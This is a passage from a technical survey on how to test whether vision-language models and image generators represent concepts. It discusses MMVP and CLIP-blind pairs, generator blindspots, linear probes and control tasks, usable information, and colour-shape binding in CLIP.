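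### Controlled edits and current models

Editing the scene instead of the caption gives the cleanest pairs. *Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests six recent vision-language models this way, which take images and text and answer in text. Each question shows four rendered views of a room, three from the original scene and one from a copy with a single edit, such as a moved or turned chair. The model has to pick the view that does not fit, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

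People got 83.3% of the 1,000 questions right. The best model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, got 39.7%, and the other five scored below 25%. When reviewers also required a valid explanation, the best score fell to 34.9%. Accuracy varied widely by type of edit. GPT-6 Astra Pro got 92.1% right when two objects had swapped places, 27.2% when an object had moved and 7.2% when one had turned. People got 76.0% right on the turned objects.

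A score of 7.2% is too low for a model that ignores the images, since blind guessing would do better. Many questions include an unchanged view that looks different only because of where the camera stands, and this decoy attracts wrong answers. In an earlier trial with 100 questions, Cao and colleagues replaced the decoy with a clear frontal view and left the edit as it was. GPT-6 Astra Pro then got every question about swapped and deleted objects right, and its score on moved objects rose from below 30% to above 60%. (They did not do this for turned objects.)

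The outputs respond to the position of a chair when the comparison is easy, but not when the model must separate a change in position from a change of viewpoint. So a low score on these questions does not mean that the outputs ignore the chair's position. A claim that a model's outputs ignore a concept always depends on which questions were asked, and one easier question can refute it.

### Pairs that CLIP confuses

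Minimal pairs only test concepts that somebody has thought of. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong et al., 2024) introduced a search that finds gaps before anyone has named them, using a second network, DINOv2, trained only on images.

1. Take a large collection of photographs. Tong and colleagues used ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics.
2. Embed every image with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L-14, and again with DINOv2.
3. Keep the pairs whose cosine similarity is above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2.
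4. Have a person look at each pair, describe a difference that CLIP seems to miss, and write a question about it.

Tong and colleagues use the term "CLIP-blind pairs" for pairs of images that CLIP places close together but DINOv2 places far apart. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, and a cosine of 0.6 to about 53 degrees.

The Multimodal Visual Patterns (MMVP) benchmark has 300 questions about 150 such image pairs. One question asks whether a dog faces left or right. A model scores a point only if it answers correctly for both images in a pair, so guessing gets 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Of the vision-language models in the 2024 study, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people.

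To find what the pairs had in common, the researchers had GPT-4 sort the questions into nine visual patterns. They then built MMVP-VLM, a version for CLIP with short captions instead of questions and 15 pairs for each pattern. A model has to match both captions to the right images. The table gives the 2024 results, in per cent, for four of the ten encoders, all at a resolution of 224 by 224 pixels.

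| Pattern | OpenAI ViT-L-14 | SigLIP ViT-SO-14 | DFN ViT-H-14 | EVA02 ViT-bigE-14+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| Presence of specific features | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| State and condition | 20.0 | 53.3 | 73.3 | 66.7 |
| Quantity and count | 20.0 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Positional and relational context | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
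| Structural and physical characteristics | 20.0 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 26.7 |
| Text | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 13.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| Average | 19.3 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 33.3 |

EVA02 has about twelve times as many parameters as OpenAI's model, but the extra size helped little with orientation or printed text. Tong and colleagues concluded that more data and larger networks help with only two patterns, colour and state. That seems slightly too pessimistic, because SigLIP and DFN solved eight of the 15 viewpoint pairs, while OpenAI's model solved two. Better ImageNet classification does not guarantee a better score on this benchmark either. At a higher resolution, the DFN model improved on ImageNet but fell to 34.8% on this benchmark.

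Many entries are below the 25% that guessing would give, and the scoring rule helps to explain this. Let u₁ and u₂ be the embeddings of the two images and t₁ and t₂ those of their captions, all scaled to length 1. A caption t selects the first image if t · (u₁ − u₂) is positive. The pair therefore counts as solved only if

t₁ · (u₁ − u₂) > 0 and t₂ · (u₁ − u₂) < 0.

Captions such as "a dog facing left" and "a dog facing right" differ by only one word. If the text encoder gives them almost the same embedding, the model will usually match both captions to the same image. Only one match is then right, and the pair earns no points because both must be. A model can therefore score close to zero without preferring wrong answers.

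The text encoder may be at fault in such a case. An output test covers every step from image to answer, so a failure does not show which step caused it.

### Encoders of 2025 and 2026 on the same test

Since 2024, much of the work on this benchmark has consisted of training existing encoders further. Several methods have an image generator reconstruct a picture from the encoder's output, which rewards the encoder for preserving more detail. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, list the published averages of three such methods on OpenAI's ViT-L-14, with DIVA at 25.9%, GenHancer at 31.9% and un²CLIP at 32.6%. Their own method uses no generator and raised the score from 17.8% to 24.2%. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025), which trains on edited images and long captions, reports a rise from 18.5% to 30.4%.

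Changing the model's design can also help. *DiffCLIP* (2025) modifies the attention mechanism to subtract noise, and reports a 5.7% gain over an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data.

*When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest average among these results, 41.5%, which means that even the best of these encoders fails on more than half of the pairs. That encoder was built from SigLIP, which already scored 37.8%. The same method raised OpenAI's ViT-L-14 from 19.2% to 27.4%.

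The test is too small to rank the methods. One pair changes a pattern's score by 6.7 points and the average by 0.7 points, so SigLIP's improvement to 41.5% means only five more correct pairs out of 135. Scores also vary between laboratories. When Han and colleagues used the public code to retrain GenHancer on OpenAI's model, it scored 25.2%, compared with the published 31.9%.

Another problem, as *un²CLIP* (2025) points out, is that the pairs were selected adversarially against the original CLIP. A different encoder may therefore score higher because it has different gaps, rather than fewer. To compare encoders fairly, researchers would have to search for each one's own blind pairs. The nine patterns also do not cover a bias towards the centre of the image. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) finds this bias even in recent CLIP variants, and notes that better perception of detail does not necessarily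 bring better coverage of the whole picture.

The encoder's failures seem to carry over to models built on it. Tong and colleagues found correlations above 0.7 between CLIP's scores on the nine patterns and those of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two vision-language models that use CLIP as their encoder. But nine patterns are few for a correlation, and some may be hard for every model. Replacing the encoder is a better test. When Han and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 by its usual recipe with their improved encoder, its MMVP score rose from 24.7% to 31.3%, or ten more pairs out of 150.

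### Gaps that the reference model shares

A search that uses DINOv2 as its reference can find only the gaps that DINOv2 does not share. If both networks ignore a difference, both give the pair a high cosine similarity, so the search never returns it. Adding a second reference model would reveal some of these gaps but would miss any that all the models share.

The cut-off of 0.6 also rules out small differences. Two photographs that differ only in the number of buttons on a shirt probably have similar embeddings in DINOv2 as well as in CLIP. CLIP-blind pairs are therefore not minimal pairs. The two images usually differ in several ways, and the person who writes the question chooses one of those differences. A concept that appears in none of the collected photographs also cannot produce a pair.

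The reference model can also wrongly separate images that a person would call alike. In the MMVP procedure, a person looks at every pair and can discard such cases. Without that step, more errors remain. In *Unveiling Glitches*, Ranjan, Wen and Bhat (2024) took photographs from a captioned collection, found the ten images most similar to each according to CLIP and according to DINOv2, and looked for disagreements. They gave the captions of these images to GPT-3.5 and asked it what CLIP was getting wrong.

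This and a second method, which distorts images and compares CLIP's choice of captions before and after, produced a list of 14 faults, including confusing action with stillness and seeing water where there is none. In one example, CLIP chose a caption placing three women in New York after the image was distorted, apparently because they were wearing Statue of Liberty hats. But GPT-3.5 received only the captions, so some of its suggestions may reflect details that the caption writers left out. Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that vague captions can misrepresent CLIP's limitations. Their list is a source of hypotheses for minimal-pair tests, but the single examples illustrating it are little evidence of how common each fault is.

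### What image generators leave out

*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau et al., 2019) identifies what an image generator omits by measuring what appears in its pictures. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The researchers ran a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a class of object, on both real and generated images and compared how much of each class appeared. If a class was common in the training photographs but rare in the generated images, the GAN was omitting it. The researchers also took photographs that contained an omitted class and reconstructed them with the GAN as closely as they could, to see what it put in the object's place.

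This method can only count the classes that the segmentation network knows. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed list of classes with a dictionary of 32,000 items, learned by an SAE trained on DINOv2's activations. To make the dictionary depend less on the SAE's random initialization, they required every item to be a weighted average of activations from real data.

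They took 10,000 images with captions from LAION-5B, the collection on which, they report, all four generators in the study were trained. Each generator produced an image from each caption. DINOv2 and the SAE then turned the real and generated images into lists of 32,000 activations, one for each item. For item k, the score is

δ(k) = σ(average activation on generated images − average activation on real images),

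where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two averages are equal, the score is 0.5. Bohacek and colleagues count a concept as suppressed if its score is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9, and call both cases conceptual blindspots.

A score of 0.1 means that 1 + e^(−z) = 10, so e^(−z) = 9 and z = −ln 9, or about −2.2. An item with an average activation of 3.0 on the real images would get this score if its average were about 0.8 on the generated ones. A score of 0.9 corresponds to a rise of about 2.2.

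(Bohacek and colleagues call the activations energies and also write the score as a ratio of probabilities. Their definitions give that second version the opposite sign. The cut-offs only make sense with the version above.)

Because SAE activations cannot be negative, a cut-off of 0.1 means that an item whose average activation on real images is below 2.2 can never count as suppressed, even if the generator never draws it. Suppose an item has an activation of 5 in one real image out of 1,000 and zero in the rest. Its average is 0.005, and if the generator omits it completely, its score is 0.499, which looks like near-perfect agreement. Bohacek and colleagues nevertheless report larger deviations for concepts that are rare in real images, so they may have scaled the activations in a way that the formula leaves out.

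They applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, and exaggerated ones included palm trees and wooden backgrounds. In all four generators the distribution of scores leaned towards suppression, most strongly in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and least in Kandinsky.

Only some of the gaps were common to all four models. None produced plain white documents, even when the caption asked for them. Only Kandinsky left out pans. All four drew almost solid black shadows under animals, and the researchers found no clear case of a concept that only one model exaggerated. The scores of the two Stable Diffusion models correlated at 0.82, compared with 0.41 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt and 0.46 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Kandinsky. Since all four models learned from the same collection, the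 differences must come at least partly from something else, such as architecture or training method.

Further training can change the profile. Bohacek and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version tuned to human preferences. For each caption, they measured the distance between the concept activations of the real and generated images. The tuned version had a lower median distance and less spread, so its images were closer in content to the real ones.

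A generator may be able to draw a concept that appears suppressed. Web captions often describe a product and omit its surroundings. If a photograph shows a bird feeder and its caption mentions only the bird, a generator that draws a bird on a branch has followed the caption. The white documents are a better example of a real gap because the captions mention them. DINOv2 and the SAE also introduce errors. If a generator draws bird feeders in an unusual style and the matching item does not respond, the score will count the feeders as missing even though a person would see them. The researchers note that the method also misses any concept that DINOv2 or the SAE represents poorly.

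A close match can also be misleading. In some of the image pairs with the smallest differences, the generated image repeated a template, such as an outline of clothing, that the model had apparently memorised. The generated image's concept activations matched those of the real image because the model had copied the template, so the match is not evidence that the model could draw the same concepts in a new setting.

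Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX appeared after the four models that Bohacek and colleagues tested, and the study does not show whether these newer models omit the same things. The method would be easy to apply to them, since it treats a generator as a black box and needs only captions and pictures.

### Missing or merely unused

A model that fails an output test for a concept may still represent the concept in its activations, even when the test uses a CLIP-blind pair. Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are about 0.32 apart, and evidence suggests that this difference can hold the information that CLIP's scores miss.

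*Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) reports that an object's rotation within the picture can be estimated accurately from the vision encoders of four vision-language models. For images of a dog, the average error with LLaVA-OneVision's encoder was 0.67 degrees. That encoder is a SigLIP model, and the two SigLIP models in the MMVP-VLM results solved only three and four of the 15 pairs on orientation and direction. The tasks differ, since a dog that faces left is not a rotated version of one that faces right, but the encoder still represents a good deal about orientation.

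Training a model on the task it failed also does not show whether it already had the ability. Cao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 700 of their questions and tested it on 201 others set in different rooms. Its score rose from 21.9% to 33.3% when it was trained on the answers alone, and to 41.8% when it was also trained on written explanations. As in the Los Angeles test, the training itself may have added the ability.

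In the CLEVR results of Gong and colleagues, OpenAI's ViT-L-14 scored 19.4% zero-shot on the number of objects in a scene and 20.2% on a task about distance. A linear probe on the same encoder reached 41.3% on number but only 23.0% on distance. The encoder held information about number that its zero-shot answers did not use, while the probe found little more about distance than those answers had already shown. This difference was not visible in the zero-shot scores, which were less than a point apart.

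## Present if a probe can recover it

A linear probe on CLIP's encoder predicts the number of objects in an image better than CLIP's own caption matching does. People who judge a model by what a probe can decode would therefore say the encoder represents number to some extent.

Their argument starts from the fact that CLIP's activations are used for more than matching captions. Developers also attach the encoder to language models and to classifiers for new tasks, and each of these components learns its own way of reading the activations. An output test covers one such component, while a probe estimates what future components could recover. The difference matters in practice because a small added layer can fix a poor readout, but recovering information that the encoder has discarded requires retraining the encoder.

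Some encoders represent concepts that their outputs cannot express. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) took encoders trained only on ImageNet, without any text, and fitted a single linear layer to map their activations to CLIP's embeddings of the same images. By comparing the mapped activations with CLIP's caption embeddings, they could use the encoders to pick out images that matched "red food" or "in a tree". On a few tasks, particularly colour recognition, the encoders beat the CLIP model that supplied the caption embeddings, although that model was about three times their size. An ImageNet classifier can only output one of 1,000 class names, so testing its outputs would hardly reveal that it represents colour.

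However, the added layer learned from CLIP what to read, so it is unclear how much of its success comes from the encoder. The same doubt applies to any probe.

### A probe experiment from start to finish

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested whether CLIP's embeddings record which colour belongs to which object. For images, their procedure was as follows:

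1. Take a trained CLIP encoder and freeze its weights.
2. Embed computer-rendered scenes that contain two objects, each labelled with its shape and one of eight colours.
3. For each shape, train a linear classifier to name that object's colour. The cube probe, for example, should answer "red" for a red cube beside a blue sphere.
4. Keep each combination, such as a red cube with a blue sphere, in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so that a probe cannot succeed by memorising combinations.
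5. Average the test accuracy over all the shapes and compare it with reference values.

The frozen encoder reached 96% accuracy, which matters for the dispute over binding. Guessing among eight colours is right 12.5% of the time, and the encoder reached 99% when the researchers trained it on the task. If the trained encoder had scored low, the images or labels might have been at fault.

Probe accuracy above chance (12.5%) is weak evidence that an encoder binds colours to objects. Someone who knew that a scene contained red and blue, but not which object was which, could name the cube's colour half the time. To account for this, Koishigarina and colleagues trained other encoders to recognise which colours and shapes were present without linking them. Probes on those encoders' image embeddings got 66% right, so an encoder that binds colours to objects should beat 66%.

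An untrained encoder is another useful comparison. (The row marked "random" in the CLIP results shows chance accuracy, not an untrained encoder.) Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, ran linear probes on two untrained convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. A probe could decode colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They also used pictures of a large letter built from copies of a small one. Probes on the same layer identified the large letter and the small letter each with more than 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. A score of 60% on a trained AlexNet would therefore be no evidence that training had taught it letters.

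Random networks do this well because a wide layer computes many different functions of the image, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth property. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, showed this in a simulation whose inputs depended on two known quantities. Once the layer had about 100 neurons, linear probes recovered both quantities almost perfectly from an untrained network, so their scores no longer distinguished it from a trained one.

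The researchers then did the reverse, predicting the activations from the two quantities, and measured how much of the variation this explained. With 1,024 neurons, the two quantities explained about 99% of the variation in a network trained with a penalty on large weights and about 20% in a random one. They also tested whether the leading directions of variation follow the known quantities, and whether a probe trained on one visual style works on another. On these tests, six pretrained vision transformers, including versions of CLIP and DINO, showed more structure than a random network, but the chosen concepts were far from dominating their activations.

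These tests require more than a concept's presence. A concept that accounts for 1% of the variation may still be easy to read and useful. Kutluozen and colleagues also point out that a concept represented faithfully along a curve scores low. Their tests are a good guard against reading too much into a successful probe, but a low score is not evidence that the concept is absent.

### Why information alone is too generous

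It may seem that a precise definition of information would settle the matter. In Shannon's theory, the mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let X be the image, f(X) the activations and Y the presence of a concept. The data-processing inequality then states that

I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

Processing an image can lose information about a concept but cannot add any. If we measure representation by the amount of information about a concept, the raw pixels represent "dog" at least as well as any layer of any network, so the measure is useless for finding out what a network has learned.

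A network need not lose anything, either. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier whose layers can all be run backwards to recover the input exactly. Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b. It passes b on unchanged and replaces a with a + F(b), where F is an ordinary stack of convolutions. Suppose a = 3, b = 5 and F(5) = 7. The block outputs 5 and 10. To undo it, compute F(5) again and subtract it from 10, which gives back 3. F itself never has to be reversible. (The real network also reshuffles the numbers between blocks, which is reversible too.)

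The network discards information only at the end, where it averages over positions and projects the result onto the classes. It still matched a standard ResNet-50's error rate of 24.7% on ImageNet, but needed about seven times as many parameters. A smaller version with 29 million parameters had an error rate of 26.7%.

Until that final step, an i-RevNet holds all the information in the image about every concept. This is true even before training, since the reversal works for any weights. If holding information about a concept were enough to represent it, even an untrained i-RevNet would represent every concept.

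CLIP is not reversible in this way, because its embedding is far smaller than the image. But a large enough probe can still memorize any set of labels for a collection of images, as long as no two images have identical activations.

### Random labels and limited probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, a language model, to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Because the tags are random, the activations cannot encode them, and a probe can only do well by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task and its accuracy on the control task selectivity.

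| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task. The large nonlinear one learns random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo represents.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. How well a probe memorises may therefore reveal little about how it solved the real task.

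Control tasks also need items that recur, as words do. Most photographs appear only once, but some collections would still work. In the Los Angeles street views, for example, many training and test images share a location, so one could assign each location to a random region and test how well the same classifier learns the assignment.

Another remedy builds the limits of the probe into the definition of information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start by fixing a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f takes activations x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each answer y. The usable information that the activations X hold about the concept Y is

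I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

Here "inf" means the lowest value that members of the family can reach or approach. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity when the predictor receives no activations and can only use the concept's overall frequency. If a concept is present in half of all images, the best prediction without the activations is 50%, which gives a log loss of 1 bit per image. If the best allowed probe gives the right answer a probability of 90% on every image, its log loss is −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits. The activations then hold 0.85 bits of usable information per image.

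If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information. With a restricted family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same Shannon information as the original text but almost nothing that an ordinary reader can use. Decrypting it increases the usable information, and a vision network can do the same for pixels. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such processing only makes existing information easier to use. On this definition, a trained layer can represent "dog" better than the pixels do, which is what people usually mean when they say a network has learned the concept.

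### A concept that no linear probe can separate

The choice of probe family alone can determine whether a concept counts as present. Suppose a layer has two neurons and every image shows two objects, each either red or blue. The first neuron's activation, a, is 1 if the left object is red and 0 if it is blue. The second neuron's activation, b, does the same for the right object. The four colour combinations are equally common. The concept is "the two objects have different colours", which is true when exactly one of a and b is 1 (their exclusive-or).

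A linear probe answers "different" when w₁a + w₂b exceeds a threshold t. To get all four cases right, it needs

- 0 ≤ t (both blue),
- w₁ > t (only the left is red),
- w₂ > t (only the right is red),
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ t (both red).

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last condition. Therefore no linear probe can separate the cases. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four correctly.

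A small nonlinear probe, by contrast, scores 100%. It can compute h₁ − 2h₂, where h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1). The result is 0 when both objects are blue, 1 when exactly one is red, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are red.

A linear probe that outputs probabilities, as logistic regression does, can do no better on average than to answer 50% every time, because moving away from 50% worsens its score on some images by at least as much as it improves it on others. The activations therefore contain 0 bits of usable information for linear probes and 1 bit, the maximum, for probes with two hidden units. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a highly nonlinear code has high total information but low usable information.

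A failed probe shows, at most, that a concept is absent relative to a family of probes. For example, linear erasure provably hides a concept from all linear probes, but nonlinear probes may still recover it. Even within one family, a failed probe doesn't prove absence, because usable information depends on the best probe in the family and training may not find it. In the Los Angeles test, training apparently missed a better classifier.

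The right probe family depends on which component will read the activations. CLIP's caption matching is linear, so a concept stored as an exclusive-or is absent for caption matching. A language model attached to the same layer can compute nonlinear functions, so it might still use the concept.

Hermann and Lampinen observed a harder case in small networks trained on strings of zeros and ones. The label depended on an easy, linear property and on a difficult one that required an exclusive-or. The difficult property matched the label 90% of the time, but networks relied on the easy one when it matched only 80% of the time. The difficult property was then hard to decode, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones, even though probes could recover single input digits with about 80% accuracy. The networks kept much of the information needed to compute the difficult property, but none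 of the probes tested could reliably recover the property itself.

### Where the probe reads

A probe can also fail because its input has already merged the relevant information with other information. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes a list of activations, called a token, for each one. Most probes use a single embedding that summarises all the tokens. In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) kept a SigLIP encoder frozen and changed only how the probe collected the tokens.

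Each image showed one small target, a circle or triangle in one of three colours, among 10 to 50 other shapes. The probe had to predict the target's colour and shape, which gives six possible answers. The researchers also edited each scene to change the right answer, and counted a pair as correct only if the probe got both versions right. Random guessing would get both right 1/6 × 1/6 ≈ 2.8% of the time.

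Probes on summaries of the whole image scored at most 3.5%. A probe that learned which tokens to weight heavily scored 93.5% without being given the target's location. When the researchers selected the right tokens for it, the score was 99.3%. All the probes used the same small nonlinear network as their classifier.

Averaging explains much of the difference. If an image has 576 tokens and a change to the target affects four of them, the average moves by only 4/576, or 0.7%, of the change in those tokens. Every other object in the scene also affects the average. The summaries changed 7 to 15 times as much when irrelevant objects changed as when the target did. When the target appeared alone, probes on the summaries were almost perfect.

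The results on photographs are more modest. Michalkiewicz and colleagues tested whether probes could recover the colours of two objects of the same kind in one picture, such as the upper and the lower animal. The probe that selected tokens according to the question got both colours right for 17% of pairs, compared with about 4% for the summaries and 2.3% for a probe that saw only the questions. Even with the correct region marked, the figure was 33%. Better selection clearly helps, but many errors remain, and the experiment doesn't show whether the encoder or the final classifier causes them.

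### Familiar concepts in new combinations

A probe may succeed on ordinary test images and fail when concepts occur together in new ways. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that superposition makes this likely. Even if every concept is a direction and activations are sums of these directions, a linear probe may not be able to recover each concept.

In the earlier example, two neurons store three concepts, A, B and C, as directions 120 degrees apart. If every image contains exactly two of the concepts, the three possible pairs produce three points that form an equilateral triangle. A researcher trains a probe for A using only images that contain A and B or B and C. If the probe's boundary is halfway between the two training points, the point for A and C lies exactly on the boundary, so the probe can't classify it. A method that uses the three directions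 and the fact that at most two concepts are active recovers A and C without error.

In this small case, some linear boundary would get all three pairs right, though the training images don't identify it. When concepts vary in strength and far outnumber the neurons, there may be no such boundary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that for a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once, nonlinear recovery needs around 920 dimensions and linear recovery around 20,000. The formulas leave out constant factors, so only the size of the gap is informative. Many real layers have between 920 and 20,000 dimensions.

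They tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true directions and could withhold combinations of concepts from training. With up to 500 concepts, linear probes got 83% right on the withheld combinations. Sparse coding, which searches separately for the few dictionary items that best explain each activation, got 92%. When given the true dictionary, sparse coding stayed at about 97% even with 10,000 concepts.

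SAEs gave no consistent advantage over probing the activations directly. Their main fault was that the dictionary items pointed in substantially wrong directions, and replacing the SAE's quick calculation with a full search did not help. Sparse coding also had trouble learning a dictionary for thousands of concepts, so the advice in the paper's title is hard to follow at the scale of a real model.

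The failure on new combinations has been shown only on this artificial data. The researchers' tests with real activations used two language models and no withheld combinations. Evidence from vision models is more encouraging. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that nonlinear probes on pretrained encoders handled unseen combinations better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, though all improved when training covered more combinations. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) tested linear probes on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models. Models whose embeddings were closer to a sum of concept directions did better on withheld combinations, and some scores on two sets of artificial images were near the maximum.

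If a probe fails on new combinations of concepts, its earlier success is less convincing, because the probe may have relied on a concept that usually accompanied the target. The failure is weak evidence that the target is absent, since a better decoder might still find it.

### Decodable but unused

The main objection to decoding is that a network may never use the information that a probe can decode. The standard example comes from *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), which studied images that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. An AlexNet trained on ImageNet chose the texture's class 41.2% of the time and the shape's class only 17.5% of the time. Yet a linear probe on its last convolutional layer identified the shape with 77.9% accuracy and the texture with 65.6%, where chance was 6.25%. Shape was harder to decode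 from later layers, which suggests that the network's classifying layers remove shape information.

Hermann and Lampinen found a similar pattern when they trained networks to classify shape, colour or texture alone. Compared with untrained networks, the relevant property became easier to decode and the others became harder, though they could still be decoded above chance. Some of what a probe finds in a trained network was therefore available before training, and training did not remove it.

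Researchers can test whether a network uses a concept by changing the concept in the activations, running the remaining layers and seeing whether the output changes. This requires knowing how to change the concept, and the obvious choice, moving the activations along the probe's weights, can be wrong.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, distinguish the direction that reads a concept from the direction that writes it. Suppose a layer has two neurons. A concept of strength c adds c to the first, and the brightness of the image, n, adds n to both. The activations are then

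(c + n, n) = c(1, 0) + n(1, 1).

The network represents the concept c along (1, 0). Brightness n adds equally to both coordinates, so the activation is (c + n, n). To recover c, a probe has to cancel the brightness, which it does with weights (1, −1), since (c + n) − n = c.

Now suppose the output depends only on the second neuron, and so on brightness but not on the concept. A researcher who adds the reading direction (1, −1) to the activations lowers the second neuron by 1, sees the output change, and wrongly concludes that the network uses the concept. Adding the writing direction (1, 0) does not change the output.

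One existing method estimates the writing direction by subtracting the average activations of images without the concept from the average of those with it. In the example, this works if both groups are equally bright, but the estimate tilts towards brightness if the images with the concept tend to be brighter. Doumanoglou and colleagues instead learn both directions together, without labels, and use the network's weights to favour concepts that influence its predictions. On artificial data, their method recovered the true pairs of directions where earlier methods failed. They also applied it to four families of vision networks and used the directions to correct mistaken predictions. Nobody knows the true writing directions in those networks, so they checked their estimates indirectly, with artificial images optimised to produce particular activations.

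## Whether CLIP lacks the information or fails to use it

When CLIP is given an image of a red cube and a blue sphere, it scores the caption "blue cube and red sphere" above the correct one about half the time. Its encoders may have lost the information about which colour belongs to which shape, or both embeddings may contain it in a form that their cosine similarity does not capture. In the second case, a small extra layer could fix the matching, even for embeddings already stored. When CLIP's image encoder is attached to a language model, errors could also occur because the language model fails to use the information the encoder supplies.

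### Colours and shapes

Koishigarina and colleagues first repeated the usual test of binding, in which CLIP chooses between the right caption for a two-object scene and the same caption with the colours swapped. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP was right 56% of the time on CLEVR scenes, and 51% and 50% of the time on two sets of computer-rendered animals.

Yet the linear probes described earlier predicted each CLEVR object's colour from the same model's image embeddings with 96% accuracy, compared with 66% for an encoder trained to ignore binding. Probes on the caption embeddings reached 100%, compared with 85% for a text encoder trained to ignore binding.

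Both results can be true at once. Suppose two images have the embeddings (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0), and their captions have the embeddings (2, 0, 1) and (2, 0, −1). The images differ only in the second number and the captions only in the third. Every image has a cosine similarity of 4/5 = 0.8 with every caption, because the third number is zero for both images and the second is zero for both captions. If we swap the second and third numbers of each caption, each image's similarity is 1 with the right caption and 0.6 with the wrong one.

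Koishigarina and colleagues looked for such a correction in the real model. They kept both encoders frozen and replaced the product u · v of an image embedding and a caption embedding with u · (Av), where A is a learned 768-by-768 matrix. They started from CLIP's own scoring and trained A to rank true captions above others, including captions with swapped colours. On unseen combinations of objects, accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR and from 50% to 94% on the less predictable set of animals. Retraining all 428 million of CLIP's parameters raised both to 100%.

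This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the claim that CLIP lacks binding. If an encoder recorded only a set of concepts, two scenes with swapped colours would have identical embeddings, and no choice of A could separate them.

The results on photographs are harder to interpret. Training A on captioned photographs raised the score on ARO's relation questions from CLIP's 63% to 82%. But the training included scrambled captions, and A can learn to give any scrambled caption a low score whatever the photograph shows. Without those captions, the score was 59%, slightly below CLIP's. SugarCrepe is a fairer test because its wrong captions are fluent sentences. On its questions about swapped words, the score rose from 62% to 69% without scrambled captions in training and to 74% with them. The correction also lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 56% to 46%.

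Crowded scenes make binding harder to read from the image embedding. Probe accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60% as the researchers increased the number of objects from two to ten. Part of this decline comes from the scoring, since a scene with three cubes counted as correct only if the probe got every cube's colour right. The text probes' accuracy stayed above 80%.

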